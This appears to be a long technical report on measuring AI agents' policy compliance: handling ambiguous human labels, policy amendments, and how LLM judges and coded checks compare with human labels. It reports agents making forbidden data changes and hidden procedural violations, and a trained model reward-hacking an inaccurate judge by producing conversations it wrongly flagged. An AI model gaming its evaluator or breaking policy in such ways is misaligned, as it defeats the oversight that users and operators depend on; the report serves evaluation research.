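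### The samples that AURA-Eval dropped

Shang and colleagues had three people label each sample when they validated *AURA-Eval*, their test of whether agents notice risks. In the final set of 243 samples, all three agreed on 165, two agreed on 67, and all three gave different labels on 11. A majority vote can't settle a three-way split, so another group of reviewers assigned final labels to the unresolved cases without changing the individual annotators' labels.

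The researchers had started with 251 samples and dropped eight. In four, the user's request was unclear, and they also removed those scenarios and others like them from the benchmark. The other four had more than one defensible label, three for the kind of response the agent chose and one for how fully its reasoning recognised the risk.

Removing eight of the 251 samples can't change the overall results much, but seven of the eight came from the 84 samples on the kind of response. On the remaining 77, the most accurate LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 65 of the final labels, or 84%. If all seven had been kept, its score could have been between 77% and 86%, depending on which labels the reviewers assigned. For the three samples with several defensible labels, choosing any single one would have been arbitrary.

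Heavier filtering can distort results much more. Shang and colleagues gave the samples to five LLM judges. The judges' answer matched the human reference label 98% of the time when all five agreed, but only about 64% of the time when just a majority or plurality did. Keeping only the unanimous cases would have made the judges look almost perfect.

Dropping ambiguous cases is reasonable when a benchmark tests whether agents follow clear rules. But it removes the cases where a good agent would ask a question or transfer the customer to a person, so the benchmark can't reward agents that do this well. If a deployed service's violation rate excludes such cases, it covers only the part of the service's work where the policy is clear.

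A benchmark maker can avoid some of this loss by moving the hard cases to a separate set and recording the reason for each, instead of deleting them.

### Keeping the disagreement

Reviewers can record a contested case without choosing a winner in three ways:

- They can use a third label, such as "the policy does not settle this".
- They can list every label that they consider defensible.
- They can keep the distribution of votes, such as seven for "complied" and three for "violated".

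For a yes-or-no question about compliance, the third label means the same as a list containing both answers. Lists are more useful when a question has several possible answers. For example, reviewers deciding which outcomes a return policy permits might accept a refund or a replacement but not a denial.

A distribution of votes preserves more information than a majority label, but if each reviewer had to choose one answer, it can still hide what they think. The table shows two invented groups of ten reviewers.

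| Reviewer's actual view | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Only "violated" is defensible | 6 | 2 |
| Only "complied" is defensible | 4 | 0 |
| Both are defensible | 0 | 8 |
| Votes when each must choose one (violated–complied) | 6–4 | 6–4 |

In group B, the eight people who accept both answers happen to split evenly when they have to choose. The two groups' votes are identical, but group A disagrees about the rule, while most of group B agree that the rule is unclear.

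*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is impossible to recover reviewers' actual views from forced-choice answers unless the instructions specify what to answer when several labels are reasonable. A "maybe" option does this if the instructions define it clearly.

Guerdan and colleagues also show how forced answers can lead an organisation to choose the wrong LLM judge. They compared eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, such as whether a comment is toxic or a summary is fluent. On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when they measured agreement with forced human labels. When they allowed for several reasonable labels, Mistral Small ranked first. Sonnet's decisions about which comments to filter out were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's. In the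 final version of the study, they tested nine models and found that the largest loss from choosing the wrong judge was 31%.

The rankings change because people and models resolve the same uncertainty differently. A person and a judge model may both find a comment toxic on one reading and harmless on another. If each has to choose one label, the person may pick "harmless" and the judge "toxic", so the judge appears to be wrong. Another judge may match the person's choice by luck.

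A large limitation of these results is that Guerdan and colleagues simulated which other labels people would have accepted, because the existing datasets contained only forced human labels. They varied the chance that a person who chose the negative answer, such as "not fluent", would also have accepted the positive one. When that chance was below about 20–30%, selecting judges by the best measure based on forced votes worked nearly as well as using their own method. The study also used models from 2024 or earlier and included no tasks about agents' compliance with policy. It is good evidence that forced labels can mislead, but it doesn't show how much they would mislead in compliance work.

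A team that already has forced labels doesn't need to start again. In the simulations, asking for both kinds of answer on 100 items recovered most of the benefit. Keeping ambiguous cases visible lets people who use the labels decide how to treat those cases. A finance team looking for money to recover may want to see every unsettled refund, while engineers comparing two agents may count only clear violations.

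### Rulings as precedents

A ruling becomes a precedent when reviewers apply it to later cases that raise the same question under the same policy wording. To make that possible, the record must include the clause and its version, the facts that mattered, the decision, the reason and the name of whoever decided. If it contains only "compliant", a later reviewer can't tell whether a new case is similar enough for the ruling to apply.

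Credal's *Tool Calling Quality, pt 1* (2026) describes an attempt to write such rules and apply them in bulk. Credal sells a platform for companies' AI agents and is reporting on its own work. People and a panel of language models separately labelled 450 sessions on whether the agent finished the task, whether it worked efficiently, whether it used its tools appropriately and whether it got stuck in a loop. Appropriate tool use meant sensible use rather than compliance with a written company policy. The panel matched the human label for appropriate tool use only 48% of the time.

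Credal's staff settled 61 sessions by hand and attributed each disagreement to one of four causes: a difference of degree, different readings of the labelling guide, finer categories on one side, or a human mistake. They then wrote a rule for each question on which people and the panel disagreed, and an AI adjudicator applied the rules to another 280 sessions. Because the panel often marked reasonable tool calls as unnecessary, the rule on tool use was to accept a human label of "appropriate" unless the session contained at least two clearly redundant calls.

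After adjudication, agreement with the human labels on tool use rose from 48% to 95%. Much of this rise follows from the rule that the adjudicator should prefer the human label in most cases. On efficiency, where the adjudicator is supposed to prefer the panel's label, agreement barely changed. The figures show that the adjudicator followed its instructions, but they are weak evidence of whether its decisions were right. To test that, Credal could have people settle a random sample of the 280 sessions without seeing the adjudicator's decisions.

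The rule on tool use does have the clear virtue of setting a threshold that anyone can check and dispute, unlike an instruction to "use good judgement about redundant calls".

### When a ruling changes the policy

If the same question keeps coming up, the owner can amend the policy so that both agents and reviewers have the answer. Ramp's *Update your policy on the fly during expense review* describes how a disputed decision can lead directly to an amendment. When a reviewer approves an expense that Ramp's agent marked as out of policy, or rejects one that it marked as within policy, the software prompts the reviewer for a reason. If the reviewer chooses "Policy is wrong", the software suggests an edit. An administrator can apply the edit immediately, while other reviewers can only propose it to an administrator.

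Ramp's *Policy Suggestions & the Policy Agent* describes a slower route. The software looks for patterns in reviewers' feedback and in cases where the agent was unsure, then asks the customer about gaps or conflicting rules in the policy. It turns the answers into proposed wording, which the customer can keep or discard.

Either route could turn a one-off exception into a general rule. A manager who approves an $82 dinner under a $75 cap may still think the cap is right. If the manager picks "Policy is wrong" because it is the closest answer, the resulting edit could raise the limit for everyone. Giving administrators the final decision on reviewers' proposals reduces this risk, but administrators can make the same mistake.

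Ramp applies a policy edit to future expenses and also re-evaluates up to 200 outstanding transactions. A dinner an employee bought on Monday may therefore be assessed under a rule written on Tuesday. This helps the employee if the new rule is more generous, but a stricter rule could penalise someone who followed the policy at the time.

For the same reason, compliance labels should stay tied to the policy in force when the agent acted. Relabelling old actions under new rules would also change past violation rates even though the agent's behaviour was the same, which would invalidate any comparison between versions of the agent.

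A ruling on what the old wording meant, unlike an amendment, doesn't change the text, so it can reasonably apply to earlier episodes if the wording itself supports it. But if the policy owner relies on something the agent never had, such as a staff training manual, the agent's reading was still defensible and the earlier label should remain "the policy does not settle this".

Old cases are also useful for testing new agents and LLM judges, and those tests need labels that match the new policy. After an amendment, the team should find every test case that depends on the changed clause and add a label for the new version, keeping the old label. This includes cases where reviewers agreed, since the reviewers may have shared a reading that the owner has now rejected. Finding these cases is much easier if reviewers recorded which clauses each label depends on.

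### A refund from two labels to a new clause

Suppose version 1 of a shop's policy lets its agent "refund up to the full price of an item that arrives damaged". On 3 June a customer reports a cracked lamp, which cost $80 plus $12 for delivery. The agent refunds $92.

One reviewer labels the agent's action "complied" because the checkout page showed a price of $92. Another labels it "violated" because the receipt lists delivery separately from the item's price. A third reviewer confirms that the lamp was damaged and that the first two reviewers had the same evidence, so the disagreement is about the meaning of "full price". The third reviewer sends that question to the head of customer service, who owns the policy.

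The owner rules that version 1 doesn't define "full price" and that both readings are reasonable. The lamp case gets the label "not settled", and both original labels stay on file with their reasons. The owner also decides that the shop should not refund delivery in future. Version 2, in force from 15 June, lets the agent "refund up to the price of the item, excluding delivery".

The team then searches for other refunds that depend on the clause. It finds three from before the amendment and, later in the month, one from after it.

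| Episode | What the agent refunded | Reviewers' labels | Recorded label | Label for tests under version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle, 20 May | Item and delivery | Complied, complied | Not settled | Violated |
| Vase, 28 May | Item only | Complied, complied | Complied | Complied |
| Mirror, 1 June | Item, delivery and $25 for inconvenience | Violated, violated | Violated | Violated |
| Lamp, 3 June | Item and delivery | Complied, violated | Not settled | Violated |
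| Clock, 18 June | Item and delivery | Violated, violated | Violated | Violated |

The kettle's label changes, even though nobody had contested it, because both reviewers happened to read "full price" generously. The vase and the mirror keep their labels because both readings give the same answer. Only the clock refund breaks version 2, because the agent made it after the new rule took effect.

For the four episodes before the amendment, the shop should report one violation, one compliant refund and two unsettled cases. If it applied version 2 to them, it would report three violations. The shop can still use the lamp case to test a new agent that has version 2 in its instructions, and a $92 refund would fail that test. If the shop tests an LLM judge against the last column, the judge's prompt also needs to include version 2.

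## How LLM judges and coded checks compare with human labels

Once people have settled the labels for a sample of episodes, an organisation can use those labels to test the cheaper evaluators that will handle the rest. The two main kinds are LLM judges and coded checks, which are fixed programs that test a rule against the trace without calling a model. The comparisons below all come from benchmarks and simulations. Judges passed nearly every forbidden action in some of them and failed most of the correct episodes in others. Coded checks made fewer false alarms but could test only some of the rules.

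### What a judge receives and returns

Im's main judge was GPT-4.1 mini. For each episode, it received the simulated customer's reason for getting in touch and the transcript, including tool calls and their results. It returned "pass" or "fail" with a reason, in a machine-readable format. Im ran it twice per episode and recorded a fail only if both runs returned "fail". A second version of the judge differed only in that it also received the full policy document.

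In *PROBE*, the simulated flight-booking service, Mishra and colleagues gave the judge a narrower task. It received the text of one rule, the relevant part of the conversation and the tool evidence, and returned "violation" or "no violation" with a one-sentence reason.

Running a judge again on the same cases shows how much its verdicts vary by chance. It doesn't show whether they are correct, since a judge that passes every episode would also give the same verdicts every time.

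Im's judge gave the same verdict on both runs in 98.2% of the 2,160 episodes, but it agreed with the benchmark's answer key on only 56.2%. The published figures give these counts:

| | Judge passed | Judge failed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key passed | 1,136 | 17 |
| Answer key failed | 929 | 78 |

The judge passed 96% of all episodes, including 92% of those that failed against the answer key. Two runs that each passed 96% of episodes at random would agree about 90% of the time, so the 98.2% agreement between runs is less impressive than it looks. Cohen's kappa between the judge and the answer key is only about 0.07.

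The judge in *PROBE* had the same weakness. Its repeated calls agreed with each other on more than 90% of labels, but it matched the human labels on 39.6%. Taking a majority vote over five runs of such a judge would remove some random variation but not the systematic errors.

### The 11 forbidden data changes

Answer keys contain errors, so a judge that disagrees with the key isn't necessarily wrong. The 120 human-labelled episodes are a better test. Im weighted them to represent all 2,160 episodes.

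The human labels recorded whether the agent handled the request correctly. The judge matched them in 58.4% of episodes and the answer key matched them in 81.8%. Answering "yes" every time would have matched them in 56.8%. The judge wrongly passed 39.9% of episodes and wrongly failed 1.8%.

In 11 of the labelled episodes, the agent changed data when it should have left them alone, as in the forbidden cancellation described at the start. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. Im then reran both versions on full transcripts, in case the shortened ones had left out the evidence, and added two stronger models, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows each evaluator's results. The 53 wrong decisions about data include the 11 forbidden changes, and the 55 fully correct episodes are those with a "yes" on all three of Im's questions.

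| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Wrong data decisions failed (of 53) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, no policy | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, no policy | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1, with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Im's coded check | 0 | 24 | 2 |
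| Answer key | 0 | 40 | 9 |

Without the policy, Sol was the only judge with balanced errors on the question about the request, wrongly passing about 13% of episodes and wrongly failing about 13%. It still passed six of the 11 forbidden changes. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the share it would pass is wide, from about 28% to 79%.

With the policy, Sol caught all 11 but also marked 73% of the fully correct episodes as failures. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 episodes, makes a wrong decision about data in 50 and gets the other 950 fully right. At these rates, Sol would fail 48 of the 50 and 691 of the 950, so about 14 of every 15 episodes it failed would be false alarms.

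Im concludes that the policy made Sol stricter but no better at telling correct behavior from incorrect. The human labels support this, but they used the final-state criterion, and a judge that reads the whole policy may well apply the every-step one. Sharma and colleagues found that agents in these simulations often break procedural rules on the way to a correct outcome, so some of Sol's 40 apparent false alarms could be real breaches that the annotators had agreed to ignore. Sorting Sol's stated reasons for those 40 verdicts would show how many.

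### Does the judge beat a constant answer?

Always answering "compliant" matched the human labels on policy compliance in 68.8% of episodes, more often than any evaluator Im tested. The small judge scored 67.2% without the policy and 67.1% with it. The answer key scored 65.3% and the coded check 59.5%. Sol scored 59.9% without the policy and 46.0% with it. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, but Sol with the policy clearly did worse than always answering "compliant".

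An evaluator that always answers "compliant" is still not a good evaluator, since it never finds a violation. When most cases are compliant, an evaluator that catches half of the violations can easily score lower because of a few false alarms. The result shows that 67% agreement is no evidence that a judge can detect violations. The human labels also limit how well any judge could score here, because the two annotators often disagreed about compliance.

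Using several models as judges doesn't necessarily help. In their study of agent insurance, Hua and colleagues had Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 label every run from τ³-Bench and the office tasks in ClawsBench, and used the majority verdict as the label. They compared these labels with labels that two people had agreed on for 30 runs from each benchmark.

On ClawsBench, the committee matched the human labels on 24 of 30 runs, with a kappa of 0.14. It caught one of the five violations people had found, and it must also have marked two compliant runs as violations. Labeling every run compliant would have matched on 25. A majority vote corrects one model's error only if the other two models get the case right, and at least two of the three models missed each of the four violations the committee missed.

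The committee did better on the airline and retail tasks in τ³-Bench, where it matched the human labels on 27 of 30 runs. But it marked 84% of all the runs there as violations. If the 30 runs had a similar mix, labeling every run a violation would have matched the human labels on about 25.

Hua and colleagues used the committee's labels as the ground truth for the rest of their experiments. This is reasonable for the τ³-Bench runs, but the committee's count of eight violations in 60 ClawsBench runs is probably too low.

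*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result. Its benchmark contains 59,997 pairs, each with one rule and one trace from an agent that operates websites. People labelled some examples to set the standard, then the model gpt-oss-120B labelled the pairs, and people reviewed cases where its labels were uncertain or inconsistent. In a separate check, people relabelled 287 pairs and agreed with the benchmark's labels on 89.8%.

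About 42% of the pairs are violations, so always answering "no violation" would match only about 58% of labels. If the 287 pairs had the same mix, kappa would be about 0.79. This is much better than the results above, but the task was also easier. Each rule contains a single constraint meant to be checkable, and the traces average 9.3 actions. The remaining disagreements came mainly from ambiguous rules and traces that required domain knowledge.

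Wen and colleagues report that large general-purpose models match the benchmark's labels more than 88% of the time. Since people disagree with about 10% of those labels, a score much above 90% could partly reflect a model's similarity to the labelling model. Small differences between the top-scoring models are therefore a poor basis for choosing a judge.

### A judge with 121 false alarms

The judge in *PROBE* made the opposite error from Im's small judge. Mishra and colleagues compared it with the labels that two people had agreed on for 207 instances:

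| | People: violation | People: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: violation | 38 | 121 |
| Judge: no violation | 4 | 44 |

The judge caught 90% of the violations, but only 24% of its flags were correct. Its kappa was 0.084 (95% interval −0.02 to 0.19), so its agreement with the human labels may have been no better than chance. Labeling every instance "no violation" would have matched the human labels 80% of the time, twice as often as the judge did.

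Its errors varied a lot by rule. It was right 65% of the time when it flagged the agent for not mentioning premium options, 18% for revealing internal pricing codes, and 12% for not suggesting a round trip. It was never right when it flagged the agent for making a change without the customer's confirmation.

The last result probably arose because this agent rarely changed data. The judge could answer only "violation" or "no violation" and may have treated a missing confirmation as a violation even when there was nothing to confirm. A "not applicable" option might have reduced these errors, although Mishra and colleagues didn't test one.

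These false alarms also affected training. The researchers were training a second model to play customers whose requests expose violations, and the judge's flags counted towards that model's reward. With one training method, GRPO, flags for unconfirmed changes rose from 133 to 302 during training. A coded check for data-changing calls made without explicit prior confirmation confirmed none of these flags. The model had learned to produce conversations that the judge wrongly flagged, which is a case of reward hacking.

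The flags did not rise in this way with a second method, DPO, which uses only the best and worst of each group of attempts and ignores the size of the reward difference. The judge was equally inaccurate in both cases, so the damage also depended on the training method. A company that trains its agent against a judge faces a similar risk, because the agent may learn to satisfy the judge instead of complying with the policy.

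Mishra and colleagues then replaced the judge with coded checks and scored every model again. The best trained models had exposed violations of 12 of the 20 rules in 50 test conversations. With the coded checks, that count fell to 11, as only the confirmation rule dropped out. The ranking of the models stayed the same.

The change was small because this score counts a rule once the model exposes at least one violation of it. Dozens of false alarms make no difference if at least one flag is correct. A violation rate would have changed far more, since the judge flagged 159 of the 207 instances and people flagged 42. The replacement checks also make errors. Three of them search the agent's messages for patterns, which can miss a pricing code described in unusual words.

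### One judge, four rules

An LLM judge that works well on one rule may be useless on another. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents for 11 kinds of misbehaviour. Programs checked for seven of them, and an LLM judge checked for the other four. To choose the judge, it compared three models' labels with the majority label of three people on 200 runs. The table gives raw agreement, with Cohen's kappa in brackets.

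| What the judge had to decide | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read the required files and no others? | 96.5% (0.85) | 85.0% (0.08) | 85.0% (−0.01) |
| Did it do what the user asked? | 72.0% (0.37) | 68.5% (−0.12) | 70.5% (−0.03) |
| Did it avoid needless changes to the computing environment? | 92.5% (−0.01) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 74.0% (−0.01) |
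| Did it avoid wasting computing resources? | 93.5% (−0.02) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 48.0% (0.01) |

Gemini 3 Flash was reliable on the first question. The other two models scored 85%, which, judging by their kappas, is about what they would have scored by always giving the same answer. All three models had trouble deciding whether the agent had done what the user asked, which requires following every action through a long log.

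Do and colleagues attribute the negative kappas on the last two questions mostly to the rarity of violations. Rarity does lower kappa, but with 200 runs, Gemini and Claude could have negative kappas alongside such high agreement only if they never flagged a run that people also flagged. Their figures also imply that people flagged at most three runs on each question. DeepSeek instead flagged too many runs on resources, where it must have flagged about half of them.

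Gemini 3 Flash became the judge for the main experiments, where it flagged one agent for making needless changes to its environment in 53% of the runs that required running or testing code. The comparison with human labels gives little reason to trust that figure, because it contains no confirmed example of this judge catching such a change. The rate could still be roughly right, since the researchers describe agents installing packages and switching versions of the code.

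### Why some judges are lenient and others strict

Part of the difference comes from the choice of judge model. When Im gave each model the same prompt without the policy, GPT-4.1 mini marked one of the 55 fully correct episodes as failed, while Sol marked 11. Do and colleagues gave three models the same instructions, and Claude flagged at most three of 200 runs for wasted resources, while DeepSeek flagged about half.

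Adding the policy changes a judge's behaviour only if the model can apply it. To recognise a forbidden cancellation, a judge has to find the clause on cancellations, look up the booking's date, ticket type and insurance in the tool results, and check them against the clause. The weaker models may have skipped these checks and judged how the conversation went, which would explain why the policy made so little difference to them. The policy did change Sol's judgments, but made them too strict by the annotators' standard.

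A judge's errors also depend on the type of rule. When a rule forbids an action, the judge may miss a violation because the evidence is in a tool result, while the conversation is polite and ends with the customer satisfied. When a rule requires an action, such as mentioning an option or asking for confirmation, the judge may fail an agent that complied, because it sees that the step is missing and doesn't check whether the rule required it in that situation.

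A judge can also be lenient because it was designed to detect something other than policy violations. Wen and colleagues tested guardrail models that companies use to detect unsafe content, and found that they often classified clear policy violations as safe. Buying two cakes when the policy allows one isn't dangerous, so a model that looks for danger is unlikely to flag it.

The base rate of violations affects how good a judge appears, even if its behaviour stays the same. Raw agreement favours a lenient judge when violations are rare and a strict one when they are common. When violations are rare, a smaller share of a judge's flags are correct, as with human reviewers. If violations were 2% of cases instead of 20%, the share of flags that are correct for the judge in *PROBE* would fall from 24% to about 2.5%.

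For these reasons, a single accuracy figure gives little information about a judge. It is more useful to report, for each rule, the share of violations the judge catches and the share of compliant cases it wrongly flags, and to measure both again after any change to the model or the prompt. An organisation also needs these two rates to correct an estimated violation rate for the judge's errors.

### Im's coded check

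Im's coded check uses two facts about each episode: whether the task called for a change to the data, and whether a change occurred. It takes the first from the benchmark's answer key. To determine the second, it searches the trace for a call to a data-changing tool that returned no error.

| | A change occurred | No change occurred |
|---|---|---|
| The task called for a change | Pass | Fail: missed action |
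| The task called for no change | Fail: forbidden change | Pass: correct refusal |

The check makes no model calls and always gives the same result for the same trace. It also names the type of error, while the answer key gives only a "fail".

Im's definition of the 11 forbidden changes guaranteed the check's perfect score on them. An episode counted among the 11 if people had judged the data decision wrong and the agent had made a change that the answer key did not call for, and the check tests for exactly that second condition. The judges' results on the 11 are still informative, because the definition did not guarantee that they would fail.

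All 53 wrong data decisions provide a fairer test of the check. It caught 24 of them, consisting of the 11 forbidden changes and 13 required changes that never happened. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task called for a change and the agent made one, but the change was wrong or came at the wrong time. For example, an agent passes this check if it cancels booking B when it should have cancelled booking A. The check also failed six of the 67 episodes in which people had judged the data decision correct.

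In 76.6% of episodes, the check agreed with the human labels on whether the agent handled the request correctly. Sol without the policy, the strongest judge, agreed with them in 73.7%. The difference is too uncertain to show which is better, or that they are equally good. The result is still striking, because the check uses only one fact per task and a search of the tool log.

Im also ran the check on the 540 episodes that had no safeguards. It found forbidden changes in 58 of 300 airline episodes (19.3%) and 2 of 240 retail episodes (0.8%). Someone relying on the small judge might have concluded that there were almost no forbidden changes.

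In a deployed service, the partial answer key that Im suggests could supply the first fact for simple requests, but not for cancellations. For those, a program could work out the expected result from the booking date, the ticket type and whether the airline cancelled the flight. This program would contain a coded version of the cancellation clause, which is more useful than Im's check but takes more work. The insurance condition is harder because it depends on the customer's reason for cancelling, which may appear only in the conversation.

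### Violations behind a correct final state

Neither Im's coded check nor an answer key for the final data can detect the near misses described earlier, in which an agent makes a permitted change without first checking that the policy allows it.

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich et al., 2026), which Im cites, studied this problem in the airline part of τ²-Bench. It found that 8–17% of data-changing calls were hidden violations, even though the final data matched the answer key.

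Judges don't reliably find these errors either. According to Im, a 2026 study by Mohammadi found that judges caught 45% of the defects in traces whose final answer was correct. A correct answer may make a judge, like a person, less likely to look for problems in the steps that led to it.

A coded check can find many policy violations if it tests the order of events. For each data-changing tool, the team lists the lookups that the policy requires first, and the program confirms that the agent made each one for the same booking earlier in the episode. This wouldn't show that the agent took the results into account. To catch an agent that looks up a non-refundable ticket and refunds it anyway, the program also has to compare the ticket's details with the rule.

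### Which rules code can check

Code works well when the trace records, in a fixed form, every fact that a rule depends on. Otherwise, the team has to record the missing fact or leave the rule to an LLM judge or a person. The rules below come from Mishra and colleagues, Hua and colleagues, and Do and colleagues.

| Rule | What a program needs | Suitable for code? |
|---|---|---|
| Don't book more passengers than the limit | The number in the tool call | Yes |
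| Don't book flights to restricted destinations | The tool call and a list of destinations | Yes |
| Don't delete files unless asked | The files before and after, and the files the user named | Yes |
| Quote prices only in US dollars | The agent's messages | Mostly, by searching for other currencies |
| Get the customer's approval before a change | A record of what the customer approved | Only if the system stores approvals separately |
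| Suggest a round trip if a return is plausible | An understanding of the customer's plans | No |
| Tell customers only what they or the tools have said | A comparison of meaning across the conversation | No |

Hua and colleagues measured how much coded checks depend on the records available to them. They wrote checks for 30 airline and retail rules in τ³-Bench. The checks detected a violation from the ordinary traces in 49 of the 274 runs that the committee had marked as violations (18%). Many of the missed violations involved approval, which customers gave in ordinary conversation. The researchers then added a step in which the agent asks the customer to approve an exact tool call and the system stores the answer. With these new records, the checks detected violations in 164 of the 274 runs (60%). They raised one false alarm in 53 runs without a violation, both before and after the change.

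Most of the remaining misses required interpretation. In 81 of them, the question was whether something the agent told the customer came from the customer or the tools. In 17, it was whether the agent was allowed to handle the request at all.

Coded checks are also limited by what each tool call records. If an agent runs a general command, the trace may contain the command but not all of its effects. A check can confirm that the user approved that exact command, but it can't determine from the trace alone which files the command deleted.

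Coded checks can raise false alarms when they apply a rule too literally. In one of Hua and colleagues' tests, a user gave an agent his wife's email address and asked it to send her hotel details. The check flagged the email because the address was in the user's message but not in the stored list of permitted recipients. In ClawsBench, a rule required the agent to verify before any destructive action. An agent read the member counts and recent messages of two small chat channels before archiving them, but the check flagged the archiving because it counted only one particular request as verification.

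Some apparent false alarms may be errors in the reference labels. Another ClawsBench rule required the agent to change its approach after more than three identical requests. The check flagged an agent that had read the same document several times around a single edit. The committee found no violation, so this counted as a false alarm, but people who labelled the same run also found a violation.

Even simple comparisons sometimes need human review. Do and colleagues compared the files before and after each run, but running a program can alter a data file without the agent intending it. They excluded temporary files automatically and inspected changes to other non-code files by hand. A company could divide the work of checking its own policy similarly. Code would check the rules that have complete records, an LLM judge could look for possible breaches of the other rules, and people would review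 the cases the judge flagged and a random sample of those it passed.

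## How judges respond to policy wording and to ambiguous cases

A judge's accuracy against human labels is measured with a single wording of the policy. If the same rules had been worded differently, the judge might have given different verdicts on the same traces, and the organisation would have reported a different violation rate. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested for this by changing only the policy and keeping the traces fixed.

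### Three tests

Weng and colleagues set three requirements for a judge:

- If a rewrite keeps the policy's meaning, the verdicts should stay the same.
- If the policy becomes stricter or more lenient, verdicts should change in that direction.
- If verdicts are unstable, the instability should fall on cases that people also find ambiguous.

A judge that ignored the policy would pass the first test and fail the second, so the two are informative only together.

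Models can also change their verdict when nothing in the prompt has changed, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. The first test therefore subtracts this background noise:

excess flip rate = share of verdicts that change after a rewrite − share that differ between identical reruns

Suppose a judge reads 100 traces three times each under the original policy. All three runs agree on 97 traces, and one run differs on each of the other three. Each trace gives three pairs of runs, and two of those pairs conflict when one run differs, so the rerun rate is 6 of 300 pairs, or 2%. The team then rewrites the policy and runs the judge once more on each trace. Nine verdicts differ from the majority of the original three, so the excess flip rate is 9% − 2% = 7%.

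A noisy judge would look sensitive to wording if we didn't subtract the rate at which its verdicts differ between identical reruns. GPT-5.4 mini changed about 8% of its verdicts after equivalent rewrites of the policy, but 6.8% differed between identical reruns.

The method makes noisy judges look slightly more consistent than they are, because a majority of three runs varies less than a single run. If a judge returns "unsafe" one time in ten on some trace, two single runs disagree 18% of the time, but a single run differs from the majority of three 12% of the time. That gap could hide a small effect of wording.

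### What rewording did to verdicts

Weng and colleagues tested four small, inexpensive models as judges on 200 to 500 traces each, and then the frontier model GPT-5.6 Sol on 200. The traces came from ASSEBench and R-Judge, two public collections of traces of agents in risky situations. The policy had six criteria, such as not sharing user data beyond what the user authorised, and each judge answered "safe" or "unsafe".

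Another model rewrote the policy in five ways. Three kept the meaning but restructured sentences, used synonyms or moved exceptions to the front. Of the other two, one softened "must not" to "should avoid" and the other described safe behaviour before unsafe behaviour. Three people compared the rewrites with the originals on six points, including the force of the rule, its exceptions and the default verdict when in doubt. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three found all six points unchanged. On the first attempt 97% passed, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they passed.

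| Judge | Verdicts that differ on reruns | Excess flips, all equivalent rewrites | Excess flips, exceptions moved | Flips from strict to lenient policy | "Unreasonable" share of flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% | 29% |
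| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% | 31% |

The study's headline figure is DeepSeek's 9.1% excess when exceptions moved to the front (95% interval 3.2% to 14.6%). Gemini's excess was 10.4% when only the sentence structure changed. Gemini also returned many verdicts that the researchers' software couldn't read. If each unreadable verdict after a rewrite counts as a flip, Gemini's overall excess rises from 7.6% to 26.6%.

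Some of the "equivalent" rewrites are arguably not equivalent. One changes "must not share private information without verified authorization" to a ban on "disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent". Authorisation can come from a manager or a contract, while consent normally comes from the person concerned, so a careful judge could reach different verdicts under the two rules. Such differences in meaning probably explain only part of the result, since Sol was tested on the same kinds of rewrite and showed no excess flips.

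A flip can also correct a mistake. In one trace, an agent properly refused an illegal request, but a judge marked the trace unsafe on every run under the original policy. The verdict changed to safe when the exception was moved to the front. The excess flip rate measures stability, so a team still needs human labels to learn which wording gives better verdicts.

Adding irrelevant details to the judge's prompt, such as a version number and a review date, changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of the small judges' verdicts, before subtracting rerun noise. Most of the changes were towards "unsafe". A team that versions its policy should keep such details out of the prompt, or at least keep them in a fixed format.

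### Strict and lenient policies

For the second test, Weng and colleagues wrote a strict and a lenient version of the policy, both covering the same six risks. Under the strict version, sharing user data is unsafe unless the user authorised that exact recipient. Under the lenient one, it is unsafe if there is clear evidence that the user didn't authorise the recipient, or if the sharing causes significant harm. They also instructed the judge to answer "unsafe" when in doubt under the strict policy, and to lean towards "safe" under the lenient one.

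Switching from strict to lenient policy wording changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Of the 516 verdicts that changed across the five judges, 515 went from unsafe to safe, which shows that the judges were using the policy.

The judges may not have changed the right number of verdicts. ASSEBench gives each trace two human labels, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard, and Weng and colleagues call a trace "clear" if the labels match. On clear traces, the four small judges still changed 30% to 68% of their verdicts. ASSEBench's standards differ from the two policies in this test, so these changes aren't necessarily errors. But they suggest that a sentence about what to do when in doubt could change a reported violation rate by tens of percentage points.

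### Are the flips on ambiguous cases?

Weng and colleagues call a flip "unreasonable" if an equivalent rewrite of the policy causes it on a clear trace. Between 18% and 43% of the small judges' flips were unreasonable, or 15% to 34% when rewrites that moved exceptions are excluded.

The share of flips counted as unreasonable is easy to misread because it includes flips that would have happened on an identical rerun and because it depends on the mix of cases. Two-thirds of the traces used to calculate Sol's share were clear, and three of the five rewrites were equivalent. If Sol's flips had been spread evenly across traces and rewrites, 2/3 × 3/5 = 40% of them would have counted as unreasonable, compared with the actual 31%.

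Sol's result is therefore better than the label suggests. Rewording the policy had no measurable effect on its verdicts overall, and many of its flips on clear traces may be ordinary variation between reruns. That variation still matters to anyone who relies on a single verdict, but wording the policy more carefully wouldn't remove it.

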